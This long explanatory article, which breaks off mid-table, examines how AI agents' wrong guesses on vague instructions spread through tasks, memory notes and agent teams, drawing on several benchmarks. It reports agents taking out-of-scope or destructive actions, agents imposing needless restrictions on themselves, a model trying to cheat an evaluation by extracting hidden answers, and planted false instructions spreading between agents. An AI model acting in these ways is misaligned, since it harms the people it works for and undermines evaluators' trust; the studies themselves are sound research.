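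Researchers studied unclear instructions before the current generation of agents. In ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2024), a language model simulated the tools and their results, so the agent's mistakes had no real consequences. According to *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, underspecified instructions in ToolEmu led agents to make unwarranted assumptions and take risky actions.

UnderSpecBench, the benchmark that Ji and colleagues built for agents that operate software, measures such actions much more precisely. It has 69 kinds of task, such as deleting an old branch of a code repository or restarting a service, each of which the team based on a documented incident, vulnerability or tool behaviour. The environment and the correct action stay the same while the wording changes in three respects:

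- how clearly the user states the intended action (four levels)
- how precisely the user identifies its target, from a unique name down to phrases such as "the old one" that fit several objects (four levels)
- how far the damage from a mistake could reach, which is either a contained area or a shared or live system (two levels)

Combining these levels gives 32 versions of each task and 2,208 instructions in total. The agents worked without anyone confirming their actions. Ji and colleagues recorded a wrong target when an agent acted on an object other than the intended one, and an out-of-scope action when it did something broader or more destructive than necessary. One run could be both, so the column for overstepping in the table below counts runs with either or both:

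| Model and harness | Acted | Overstepped, when it acted | Overstepped, all runs | Wrong target, all runs | Out of scope, all runs | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 48% | 56% | 27.0% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 44.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 48% | 58% | 27.9% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 38.3% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 48% | 68% | 32.6% | 24.3% | 31.4% | 31.8% |
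| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 57% | 56% | 32.2% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 in OpenCode | 83% | 56% | 46.3% | 31.8% | 44.4% | 1.7% |

The paper's abstract gives an overstepping rate of 55.8% to 67.8%, but this counts only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the rate was 27.0% to 46.3%. DeepSeek V4 in OpenCode and Haiku in Claude Code overstepped equally often when they acted, but DeepSeek overstepped in far more runs overall because it acted in 83% of them and Haiku in only 48%. A comparison limited to runs in which the agents acted would not show this difference.

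Making the target unclear did the most damage of the three changes in wording. Among runs in which agents acted, the share that hit a wrong target rose from 9.6% when the user named the target uniquely to 75.1% when the description was vaguest. The agents usually picked a plausible object from what they could see and went ahead. Making the intended action vague did less harm, presumably because an agent that knows which object is meant can often work out what to do with it.

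The amount of damage a mistake could do made almost no difference to how often the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the consequences were contained and in 64.0% when a mistake would have spread to others and been impossible to undo. The test covered only two levels of danger, and the agents had to infer the danger from the wording. Still, an invoice agent that behaved like this would be about as likely to guess the bank account for a payment of €200,000 as for one of €200.

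The rate of out-of-scope actions also depended on the task. They occurred in 14.4% of runs on tasks such as closing tickets, 59.8% on deployment and web traffic, and 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to shared controls, since closing a ticket changes only that ticket, while changing a routing rule affects everything that passes through it. Similarly, an agent in the accounting system that changed the default payment terms to get one invoice paid would affect other invoices that use those terms.

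The benchmark accepts only one correct action per task, so it may count a few defensible alternatives as failures. It also weights all 32 versions of an instruction equally, although people at work surely don't write the vaguest version as often as the clearest. A more realistic mix would change the overall averages quite a lot, so the comparisons between clear and vague wording are more useful than the averages.

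### Well-cited answers to a different question

Research reports have to be measured differently, because there is no database to compare before and after. UNDERSPEC-DR, the framework Wen and colleagues built for research agents, starts from questions that three junior researchers reworded after an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 pairs of first and final questions, the final version contained something new. The first version lacked the scope, such as a period, place or population, in 45% of these pairs, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer, such as which criteria to compare, in 33%. About a fifth of the pairs lacked more than one of these.

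Wen and colleagues then had a language model remove the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing test sets, and checked and corrected the results by hand. The artificial questions seem fairly realistic. When the team applied the method to the researchers' own questions, another model could tell the results from the originals only 54% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

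Three agents answered both the complete and the incomplete questions. DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch use fairly small models trained for research, and the third agent was GPT-5.4 with search tools. When the questions had lost all the removable details, the agents responded as follows, with ranges across the three test sets:

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption and went on | Showed no sign of noticing |
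|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

When only one kind of detail was removed, no agent asked in more than 9.5% of runs on any test set, and in many cases none asked. Wen and colleagues used a language model to sort the responses, and its labels closely matched their own on a sample of 192. But the model could use only the agent's written reasoning and answer, so an agent that noticed the omission but didn't write about it would be in the last column. DR Tulu's low rate of asking may also reflect its design, since its public version doesn't support follow-up messages.

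On ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions with a grading scheme for each, removing all the details lowered the average score by 60% to 65%, depending on the agent. On the other two sets, scores fell by 26% to 53%. Missing scope and terminology usually did more harm than missing preferences.

However, the citations held up. For DR Tulu, the share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them was about 50% with complete questions and 51% with the barest ones. For GPT-5.4 it was 71% and 69%, which is not a statistically significant difference. (Tongyi DeepResearch doesn't give explicit citations, so the team couldn't include it.)

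A report can have good citations and still answer the question poorly, because a citation can support a claim that the reader has no use for. One question was about the benefits and risks of inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that helps blood to clot, for bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the mention of tonsils was removed, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Someone who checked the sources might find no problems and not realize that the report was about the wrong patients.

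In three of the four comparisons, runs in which an agent stated an assumption lost more quality than runs in which it noticed nothing missing. Agents may notice serious omissions more readily than mild ones, so the runs with stated assumptions would contain the harder cases. Stating an assumption probably doesn't itself make an answer worse. The comparison also doesn't account for the fact that a reader could correct a stated assumption.

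The grading raises the same question of fairness as the unstated rules in AM-Bench. An agent asked about "a fungus" cannot know that the grader has a particular species in mind. The scores show how far an answer can be from what the user needs, but part of the drop in scores was unavoidable for any agent that didn't ask.

### How far these rates carry over to real work

None of these benchmarks was designed to estimate how often an agent guesses wrongly in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately created the gaps, and some are far larger than a typical omission. For example, people rarely give an agent a file and a list of prohibitions without saying what to do. In this respect, agents should do better in real work than in the tests.

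Real users can also step in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study of how people use its models. When customers used the models through Anthropic's programming interface, people had some form of oversight over 87% of tool calls on simple tasks and 67% on complex ones. The study also found that on complex tasks, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. These results are more encouraging than AM-Bench's, but they don't show whether the agent asked about the right gaps.

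Oversight may not catch many wrong guesses. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of the permission requests they see. Many of those requests are no doubt harmless, but a manager who approves a €4,000 payment against a €4,000 invoice can't tell from the request that a €500 credit note exists.

People guess wrongly too, and the manager's realistic alternative to the agent is a clerk. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build AI agents, gave some of its tasks to human participants. The participants went back to a simulated client with questions throughout the job, typically more than 20 times per attempt, but the mistakes they reported most often were still going ahead on an unverified assumption or with partial information. A 10% wrong rate for the agent might be acceptable if the clerk's was 12%, and the manager won't know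 unless she measures both on the same invoices.

The benchmarks are most useful to her for checking her own numbers. In AM-Bench, agents asked a question in only about 5% of runs with constraint gaps, so she might doubt that her agent's guess rate is as low as 80%. Raising it to 95% for all five gaps would increase the chance of at least one wrong guess from 34% to 39%. Keeping it at 80% but raising the wrong rate from 10% to 50% would increase that chance to 92%. Since most agents guess without asking, she should spend most of her trial runs measuring how often her agent's guesses are wrong.

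## Estimate how far a wrong guess spreads within one task

The manager knows from the trials how likely a run is to contain a wrong guess about credit notes, but she also needs to know how much of the run that guess would spoil. Suppose the agent takes 40 steps to do the payment job. It reads invoices and supplier records in the first seven steps and fills in the amounts at step 8. In the remaining 32 steps, it sends the payments, updates the ledger, writes to the suppliers and forecasts the company's remaining cash. If it wrongly decides at step 8 to pay in full, all 32 later steps could go wrong, or only a few if something exposes the mistake early.

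### Steps that fail independently

The simplest model of a long task treats every step as a separate risk. If each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened at the others, and a single failure spoils the task, then the chance of completing n steps is:

chance of success = pⁿ

If an agent gets each step right with probability p = 0.99, its chance of getting all 40 steps of a task right is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, so it would fail about a third of its 40-step tasks.

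Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged the formula to find the longest task that an agent can complete with a given chance of success, s:

number of steps = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

For a 50% chance of success, this gives 69 steps when p is 0.99 and 138 steps when p is 0.995. Halving the error rate doubles the number of steps, so a small gain in single-step accuracy can make an agent much better at long tasks. The formula assumes accuracy stays constant and the agent never corrects a mistake, and Sinha and colleagues offer it only as an illustration.

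*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same idea to time instead of steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had recorded how long people needed for each of 170 tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and how often agents completed them. Ord found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted these results about as well as METR's own curve. In this model, each agent has a half-life, which is the length of task it completes half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

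The half-life can make an agent seem more reliable than it is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, succeeded half the time on tasks that took people 59 minutes. Under the half-life model, it would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks about one seventieth as long, or less than a minute.

### When one mistake leads to more

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how one mistake can lead to more in programs that learn by imitating an expert, such as a person steering a car in a racing game. If the expert never leaves the track, the program never sees how to get back onto it. One mistake can put the car in an unfamiliar position, where the program is more likely to make another.

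Suppose such a program errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. Over T steps, it can make as many as T²ε additional mistakes on average. With a 1% error rate and 40 steps, this upper limit is 16 mistakes, while independent errors would add up to 0.4. The limit grows with the square of T because a longer task offers more chances of a first mistake and more steps for it to spoil. If the first mistake spoiled every step after it, 40-step runs would average about 7 wrong steps and 80-step runs about 25.

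Ross and colleagues also showed that damage grows only in proportion to the length of the task if the expert could get back on course within a few steps of any mistake. For this result, ε has to be the error rate in the situations the program itself gets into. If the program lost three steps to each mistake, it would lose about 1.2 steps on average over the 40-step run.

### A wrong guess enters once

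The invoice agent's wrong guess differs from both kinds of mistake. After step 8, the agent may copy every amount, send every payment to the right account and add up the ledger correctly, but these steps are still wrong because they all use the amounts from step 8. Unlike the car off the track, the agent is also in a familiar situation, since a payment list without deductions looks ordinary.

This makes the independent-step model misleading even when its average is right. Suppose the agent's only error is a wrong guess about credit notes, which it makes in 8% of runs, as in the earlier example, and nothing exposes the guess. Then 92% of runs have no wrong steps and 8% have 32 wrong steps after the guess, an average of about 2.6 per run. If independent slips produced the same average, about 93% of runs would contain at least one. The manager would find those slips almost as soon as she looked,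 but she could look through several runs without seeing the wrong guess.

To estimate how far the guess spreads, she needs the chance that something exposes it. Let h be the chance at each later step that the agent, the harness or a person notices the wrong guess and corrects it. If m steps remain, then:

chance that the guess survives to the end = (1 − h)ᵐ

average number of later steps affected = [1 − (1 − h)ᵐ] ÷ h

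The second formula counts a step as affected if nobody had noticed the guess when the step began. Suppose that the agent sends the payments at step 20. With 32 steps remaining after the guess, the results for three values of h are:

| Chance of detection per step (h) | Guess survives until payment | Guess survives to the end | Later steps affected, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 32 |
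| 0.02 | 80% | 52% | 23.8 |
| 0.1 | 31% | 3% | 9.7 |

Raising h from 0.02 to 0.1 leaves almost no wrong guesses that go undetected for the whole job, but nearly a third of wrong guesses still reach the bank. For the invoices, catching a wrong guess before step 20 matters much more than catching it by step 40.

The value of h also determines how much a longer job would raise the average number of affected steps. As the number of remaining steps grows, that average approaches 1/h, which is 50 steps when h is 0.02 and 10 when h is 0.1. At the higher rate, the average for the 40-step job is already close to 10, so adding steps would hardly increase it.

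These formulas assume that every later step depends on the guess. If only half of them use the payment amounts, the average number of affected steps should be halved too. The formulas also assume that h is the same at every step, although wrong guesses are usually caught at particular points. If the agent's only real check were reconciling the supplier accounts at step 30, and it caught 48% of wrong guesses there, the same 52% would survive to the end. But the average would rise from 23.8 affected steps to about 27, and the check would come after the payments had gone out.

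A single average for h can also hide wrong guesses that nothing in the job would expose. Suppose half of all wrong guesses have a 4% chance of detection per step and the other half have none. The average is still 2%, but 64% of the wrong guesses remain undetected instead of 52%. Many wrong guesses about unstated rules are probably undetectable, because they can leave the books consistent.

The manager can estimate h from trial runs in which the agent guessed wrong. She counts how many times the agent or a check corrected the guess and divides by the number of steps that began with the guess uncorrected. If 20 runs produced ten corrections over 500 of those steps, h would be 10/500, or 0.02. If she has too few of these runs, she can stop a run after step 8, put the wrong amounts into the payment list and let the agent continue. The agent's own wrong guesses are better evidence, though, because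 it might treat an inserted amount differently from one it chose itself.

### Damage that stays in the document

Nobody seems to have measured h for wrong guesses directly. Several studies have measured how errors in general accumulate over long tasks, and some of their results apply to guesses better than others.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested language models on chains of edits to documents from 52 professional fields. The Microsoft researchers used edits that a second edit could reverse. For example, a model had to split a charity's ledger into files by type of expense, then merge them back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original document, so the researchers could measure damage without writing any correct answers. Their software compared the contents and ignored harmless changes in layout.

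Each of 19 models made 20 edits, in ten pairs. By the end, the documents had lost half their content on average, counting both missing and incorrect material. The three best models lost about a quarter:

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 10 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a severe failure by edit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
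| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |

About 80% of all the damage came from severe failures, which are pairs of edits that lowered the score by at least ten points. The smooth decline in the averages is therefore misleading. Individual documents often went through several edits almost unharmed and then lost a large part of their content at once. The best models tended to corrupt content where weaker ones deleted it. A wrong figure in a ledger is easier to overlook than a missing row, which changes the number of rows.

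These errors were closer to slips than to wrong guesses, because the instructions said exactly what to do. But the damage persisted as it would after a wrong guess. Each edit took place in a new session, where the model saw only the current documents and had no record of its earlier edits. If it corrupted an amount in the third edit, the fourth edit started from the corrupted amount, and the model had no original to compare it with. Wrong payments in the invoice agent's ledger would carry forward in much the same way.

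The study also shows that short trials can be poor predictors of how a model will do on a long job. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits (91.5% and 91.1%), but after twenty, GPT-5 scored 48.3% and Kimi K2.5 scored 64.1%. Each extra 1,000 tokens of document (roughly 750 words) lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 after twenty. The manager should therefore run her trials to the last step, with as many invoices as the real job has.

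Four GPT models scored about six points lower on average when given a basic harness with tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and GPT-5.4 scored three points lower. When the team extended the test to 100 edits, GPT-5.4's score fell below 60%, although most of the damage came in the first 50 edits.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the researchers' later clarification, describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking that did not measure whether tasks succeeded or users were satisfied. Strong models lost roughly 19% to 34% over the 20 edits, but less than 1% on Python code. Deployed products can reduce the damage with verification loops and field-specific tools. In the detection model's terms, the experiment deliberately set h close to zero. Its results are a reasonable warning for a company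 that lets an agent edit its accounts unchecked, but are probably too pessimistic for one that reconciles them after every run.

### Models that make more mistakes after a mistake

A wrong guess might also make the agent more likely to make further errors. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task that required no outside knowledge or planning. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even Qwen3-32B, the best of the open models they tested first, had made an error in more than half of its runs.

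Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. To test whether this was only because the text had grown longer, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, some of them wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model became. Very large models performed well with a long history of correct answers but did worse when the history contained mistakes. The researchers call this self-conditioning, because a model's earlier output influences what it does next.

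Models that reason before answering did not have this problem. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Most current agents use models that reason, so self-conditioning may matter less for the invoice agent than it would have for an older one.

But reasoning doesn't necessarily remove the original error. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the total, even if the total was already wrong. A model could therefore get every later turn right by this measure and still finish with the wrong total. The invoice agent could likewise execute 32 steps perfectly with amounts that ignore credit notes. The experiment is good evidence about whether old errors cause new ones, but it doesn't measure how often a model finds and fixes an old one.

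### Where long tasks break

Real tasks have more varied steps than adding up numbers. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HORIZON, a benchmark that makes tasks longer in stages by adding subtasks. The researchers collected more than 3,100 runs involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They compared task lengths using GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025.

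Success generally held up or declined slowly over the first stages and then dropped sharply. The drop came early on websites and with robots, and later on operating systems and databases. The independent-step model instead predicts the largest fall at the beginning. If each subtask had a 90% chance of success, the rates for one to four subtasks would be 90%, 81%, 73% and 66%. The sharp drop suggests either that failures in one subtask affect others or that the added subtasks were harder. HORIZON can't fully separate these explanations, because its longer tasks also require more planning.

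The researchers then had a language model sort the failed runs into seven categories of cause. On 40 of those runs, they compared the model's labels with a human expert's and found a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The kappa between two human experts was 0.61. Planning errors, limited memory and forgotten instructions accounted for a large part of the failures.

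Two of the database examples closely resemble the invoice case. In one, someone asks an agent to "show churned users", meaning customers who have left, without defining the term. The agent guesses and counts everyone who hasn't logged in for 30 days, but the company uses another definition. In the other, an agent builds a table without filtering out deleted records, so every later analysis that uses the table gives inflated results, even if the analysis itself is sound.

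HORIZON doesn't provide a rate for wrong guesses, though. Its category for instruction failures combines failures caused by unclear instructions with those where the agent misunderstood clear ones, such as putting a block into a matching bowl after a request for a mismatching one. A run can also belong to several categories, so if a wrong guess about churned users led to a bad plan, the same run could count as a planning error.

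### Whether agents recover as they go

Agents sometimes notice and fix their own mistakes, so these models may be too pessimistic for some guesses. A coding agent that guesses the wrong name for a function usually gets an error message when it runs the program, and can then look up the right one. For such a guess, h might be close to 1. But the accounting system will accept a full payment on a €4,000 invoice without showing an error, even if the supplier has issued a €500 credit note.

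Researchers have looked for signs of recovery in how success rates fall as tasks get longer. In 2025, Ord took the constant failure rate as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes, but in February 2026 he changed his mind about the constant rate. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* cites an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fitted a more flexible curve to METR's results. The curve's shape parameter is 1 if the risk of failure stays constant during a task and below 1 if it falls. Hamilton estimated it at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans. These estimates could mean that agents become less likely to fail once they get past the early steps, and that the risk falls even more for humans.

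*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this conclusion doesn't follow. If half of all tasks have a 1% risk of failure at every step and the other half have a 10% risk, the average risk at the first step is 5.5%. After 20 steps, most of the surviving runs are on easy tasks, so the average risk among them has fallen to about 2.2%, even though no agent has recovered from an error and the risk within each task hasn't changed. In the Microsoft document study, Claude Opus 4.6 had a severe failure in 13.7% of runs during the first pair of edits. At a constant rate, about 77% of runs would have had one by the tenth pair, but only 49.7% did. The same effect may explain the difference, if the most fragile documents failed first.

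Running the same task several times helps separate the two effects. If tasks differ greatly in difficulty, two runs of the same task will tend to succeed or fail together. Zhao used this agreement to reanalyse two public releases of METR's data and found no clear evidence that risk falls during a task for any model. For the five most capable models in the earlier release, the results suggested that risk rises. In the later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human working times. When Zhao used only tasks for which METR had timed people, none of the ten most capable models showed a clear rise.

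These results rest on assumptions that the data can't confirm, including that a long task is like a short one continued for longer. Even if the risk rises, errors may not be compounding, because long tasks may just be harder for agents than the time humans take on them suggests. Zhao recommends observing the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs and deliberately inserted errors. That would come much closer to measuring h, since METR's data record whether an agent finished a task but not whether it noticed a mistake along the way.

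### Longer tasks and wrong guesses

In a 2025 paper, METR estimated that the length of tasks agents complete half the time, measured in human working time, was doubling every seven months. By 2026 the estimated doubling time had shortened to about four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Under an independent-step model, this growth would come from a steep fall in the error rate per step, and someone might reasonably expect the damage from wrong guesses to fall too.

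Recent measurements support part of that argument. OpenAI's coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Under the half-life model, doubling the length of a task should have reduced the 46% to about 21%, so the agents did better than predicted on the longer tasks. But the tasks differed greatly, with agents succeeding in 79% of cases when monitoring the training of models and 25% when writing code for running them. OpenAI also warned that its staff might have changed which tasks they handed over as the models improved.

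People disagree about how much of the progress measured on benchmarks carries over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that real work is messier than benchmark tasks and that agents manage much shorter tasks in real work. He calculates that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than in extrapolations of METR's chart.

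Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the measurements are also getting harder to make. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, its estimate of task length depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden information about the expected answer. The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks. One required models to design new evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

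The tasks behind METR's original trend all had answers that a program could check. An agent can get much better at such tasks without getting better at recognising that a manager would want credit notes deducted. The growth in task length is therefore strong evidence that agents now make fewer execution errors, but much weaker evidence that they notice when an assumption is wrong.

More capable agents also get longer jobs. Suppose the manager extends the payment job to 80 steps by having the agent also prepare the month's accounts, and the agent still guesses at step 8. If h stays at 0.02, the average number of affected steps rises from 23.8 to 38.3. The detection rate h would have to double to 0.04 per step to bring the average back to about 24.

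## Estimate how a wrong guess passes to later tasks and other agents

When the payment job ends, the wrong guess about credit notes may already be in the ledger, in the suppliers' confirmations and in the agent's saved notes. A later task can start from any of these, so the manager needs to know what could pass the guess on and how many later tasks would rely on it.

### What carries a guess out of a task

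There are five common carriers, and at each of them the guess can lose the mark that it was a guess:

- Saved memory: many harnesses let an agent keep notes and add them to the context of later runs. "I assumed full payment because nobody mentioned credit notes" would warn next week's run. "Pay in full" would look like company policy.
- Summaries: when a job produces more text than the model can handle at once, the harness may replace the earlier part with a summary. Summaries tend to keep conclusions and drop the reasons for them, including the reasons for doubt.
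- Files and records: an accounting system has a field for the amount of a payment, but usually none for how the agent arrived at it.
- Instructions for a sub-agent: an agent can hand part of its job to another agent and write the instructions itself. If it writes "pay each supplier the invoice total", the sub-agent has no gap to notice, because the guess has filled it.
- Messages: when several agents share a conversation, a second agent may repeat the first one's guess. A third agent then sees two statements in agreement, although both come from one guess.

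In *OptionWorld*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded a case in which an agent's guess became a standing instruction. Their benchmark simulates 60 days of a personal assistant's work on matters such as housing, insurance and family care. Most of the agents started a new conversation each day and relied on saved notes and feedback to continue earlier work, though they could reopen old records.

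On day 19 of one run, an agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max tried to act on its user's rent review. The system rejected the attempt because the evidence did not match the procedure. The agent guessed that a record was missing. Its first draft of a note described the records as "likely incomplete" and allowed for another explanation, but the system did not save the draft because it was over the length limit. The shorter notes that the agent then saved left out the doubt and kept only the plan to retry after "a companion entry" appeared. On day 24, two days before the deadline, the agent reported that it had not retried because no such entry had arrived, although the rejection had never required one.

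In the same run, the agent handled a daily quota on another matter correctly, waiting for it to reset and trying again the next day. So it could retry, but it did not reliably distinguish the system's conditions from its own explanations. Across the benchmark, unnecessary restrictions that agents imposed on themselves were the main problem in 18.9% of the 1,936 failures the researchers classified. Some of these restrictions did not involve a saved note, so the figure is not an error rate for memory.

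Zhang and colleagues also tested how strongly a false note affects an agent that inherits it. They gave an older model, Qwen3-Max, a note that wrongly forbade it to contact anyone, and let it continue ten times from each of six saved points. The model made the permitted inquiry in 5 of 60 runs. It did so in 8 runs when the researchers reworded the note without changing its meaning, and in all 60 when they corrected it. When they kept the false note but reordered the records and told the agent that a temporary wait was over, it also made more inquiries. An inherited note can therefore strongly influence an agent, but other information in the context can weaken that influence. A note about permissions may also affect an agent more than one about payment practice, since developers presumably train models to respect prohibitions.

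Keeping the doubt in the note doesn't resolve it. In another OptionWorld case, two agents each found a credit memo from a supplier and a conflicting record of a debit for the full amount. The agent built on Grok 4.6 noted the conflict and set a reminder to watch it. The one built on DeepSeek V4 Pro obtained confirmation and carried out the approved action before the deadline.

### The reproduction number

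Epidemiologists describe how a disease spreads by the average number of people that one infected person infects. The same idea works for guesses. Let the reproduction number, R, be the average number of further tasks that directly take over a wrong guess from one affected task. If R stays the same from one round to the next, the first affected task leads to R more, those lead to R² more, and so on. When R is below 1, the sum is finite:

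average number of tasks affected = 1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

| R | Tasks affected after ten further rounds | Tasks affected in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 32 | No limit |

When R is 1 or above, the average total grows until someone intervenes or the tasks run out. Just below 1, a small error in estimating R changes the average total a lot. Lowering R from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces it from 10 tasks to 5, while lowering R from 0.6 to 0.5 reduces it only from 2.5 to 2.

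To measure R for the note, the manager can put "pay in full" into the agent's memory in a test system and run the following week's job many times. An agent that only opens the note has not adopted the guess. The manager can use the definition in *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which counts a false claim as adopted if the agent's output states it, or if the agent's conclusion or action would no longer hold without it.

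She also needs runs without the note, because the same model might make the same wrong guess again even without it. Suppose the agent wrongly pays in full in 68% of the runs with the note and 8% of those without it. The note then accounts for the difference of 60 percentage points, so R is 0.6 if the guess can pass only to the next weekly job. One wrong guess would affect 2.5 payment jobs on average. If each job overpaid a supplier by €500, the average loss would be €1,250 rather than the €500 lost on the first job alone. About 40% of wrong guesses would affect only the first job, while 13% would affect five or more.

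The note may stay in memory after a week in which the agent ignores it, and the agent may follow it the week after, which this calculation leaves out. If nobody deleted the note and it misled the agent in 60% of later weeks, about 32 of a year's 52 weekly jobs would be affected (the first, plus 0.6 × 51), and the loss would be nearly €16,000. R would be about 31, not 0.6, because the first job would have passed the guess directly to about 31 others. If the agent followed the note half as often, about 16 jobs would still be affected. The manager therefore needs to find out how long the harness keeps notes, as well as how often the agent follows them.

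The contributions of different carriers add up, so R can exceed 1 even when each contribution is below 1. If each affected job also passed the guess to an average of 0.5 other tasks through the ledger, and those tasks passed it on at the same rate, R would rise from 0.6 to 1.1.

### One error in six teams of agents

Xie and colleagues tested how far a single error spreads among collaborating agents. They built teams of three or four agents with six software frameworks. At the start, they planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in one agent's standing instructions. In five of the frameworks, every agent had adopted the error by the end of every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% of agents did.

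How the error spread depended on the team's structure. In chains, where each agent passes documents to the next, the error advanced one stage at a time. In teams with a central supervisor, it reached all the workers soon after the supervisor adopted it. In shared conversations, it reached everyone within three steps. Some teams had a reviewer, but this didn't reliably stop the error. The reviewer in the LangChain team, for example, saw only what the earlier agents had produced.

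In the two frameworks with a central agent, an error that started with that agent reached 100% of the team, while one that started with a worker reached 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. If the invoice agent directs several sub-agents, its guess about credit notes is therefore more dangerous than the same guess by a sub-agent that only drafts confirmations.

These rates are probably too high for most wrong guesses, because models are supposed to follow their standing instructions. When the researchers inserted a false claim as a plain message instead, it rarely reached the final output. The main exception was the MetaGPT framework on maths problems, where the claim reached the output in 46.7% of runs. The two results can't be compared exactly, because one test counted agents and the other counted finished outputs. But they do suggest that "pay in full" is more likely to spread as an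 instruction to a sub-agent than as a remark in a shared conversation.

However, *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Jamshidi and others in which false statements faded as they passed along a series of agents, though correct information was also lost. Whether errors generally grow or fade between agents is still an open question.

Xie and colleagues offer a threshold that resembles R = 1. An error tends to grow in its early stages if:

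β × ρ > δ

Here β is the chance that an agent picks up the error from a given colleague in one round, and δ is the chance that an agent with the error drops it. ρ measures how densely the agents are connected (the largest eigenvalue of the table of who reads whose output). In a team where everyone reads everyone else, ρ is the number of agents minus one. With β at 0.1 and δ at 0.3, an error would grow in a team of five, because 0.1 × 4 is more than 0.3, but fade in a team of three, because 0.1 × 2 is less.

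The threshold doesn't help with a one-way chain. Nothing an agent writes ever comes back to it, so ρ is zero and the formula never predicts growth. But the planted error still reached most or all of the agents in the chains. Xie and colleagues call their criterion a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk. For a chain, the manager would do better to estimate the chance that the next agent adopts the error at each hand-over, then multiply those chances.

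When the researchers corrected the error at step 2, an average of 1.0 rounds of work had already been contaminated. The average was 2.9 rounds for corrections at step 4 and 3.9 for corrections at step 6. These averages are close to what simple counting would predict, but they show how much work someone would have to recheck. They aren't evidence that late corrections fail more often.

### Where several agents' work comes together

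Suppose one agent works out the amounts, a second looks up the suppliers' bank details, and a third combines the two and releases the payments. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, represents such arrangements as a delegation graph, which has an arrow from each agent to every agent that uses its output. The quality of an agent's work then depends on its inputs as well as its own ability:

effective quality = own quality × combined quality of the inputs

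Azevedo gives three rules for combining the qualities of the inputs. The product rule multiplies them, which suits work where each input adds its own risk of failure. The weakest-link rule takes the lowest quality. The weighted mean averages the qualities, weighting each input by its importance, which suits work where a good input can partly make up for a bad one.

If the amounts are right in 92% of runs, the bank details in 80%, and the third agent does its own part correctly in 95%, the rules give:

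| Rule | Combined quality of inputs | Effective quality |
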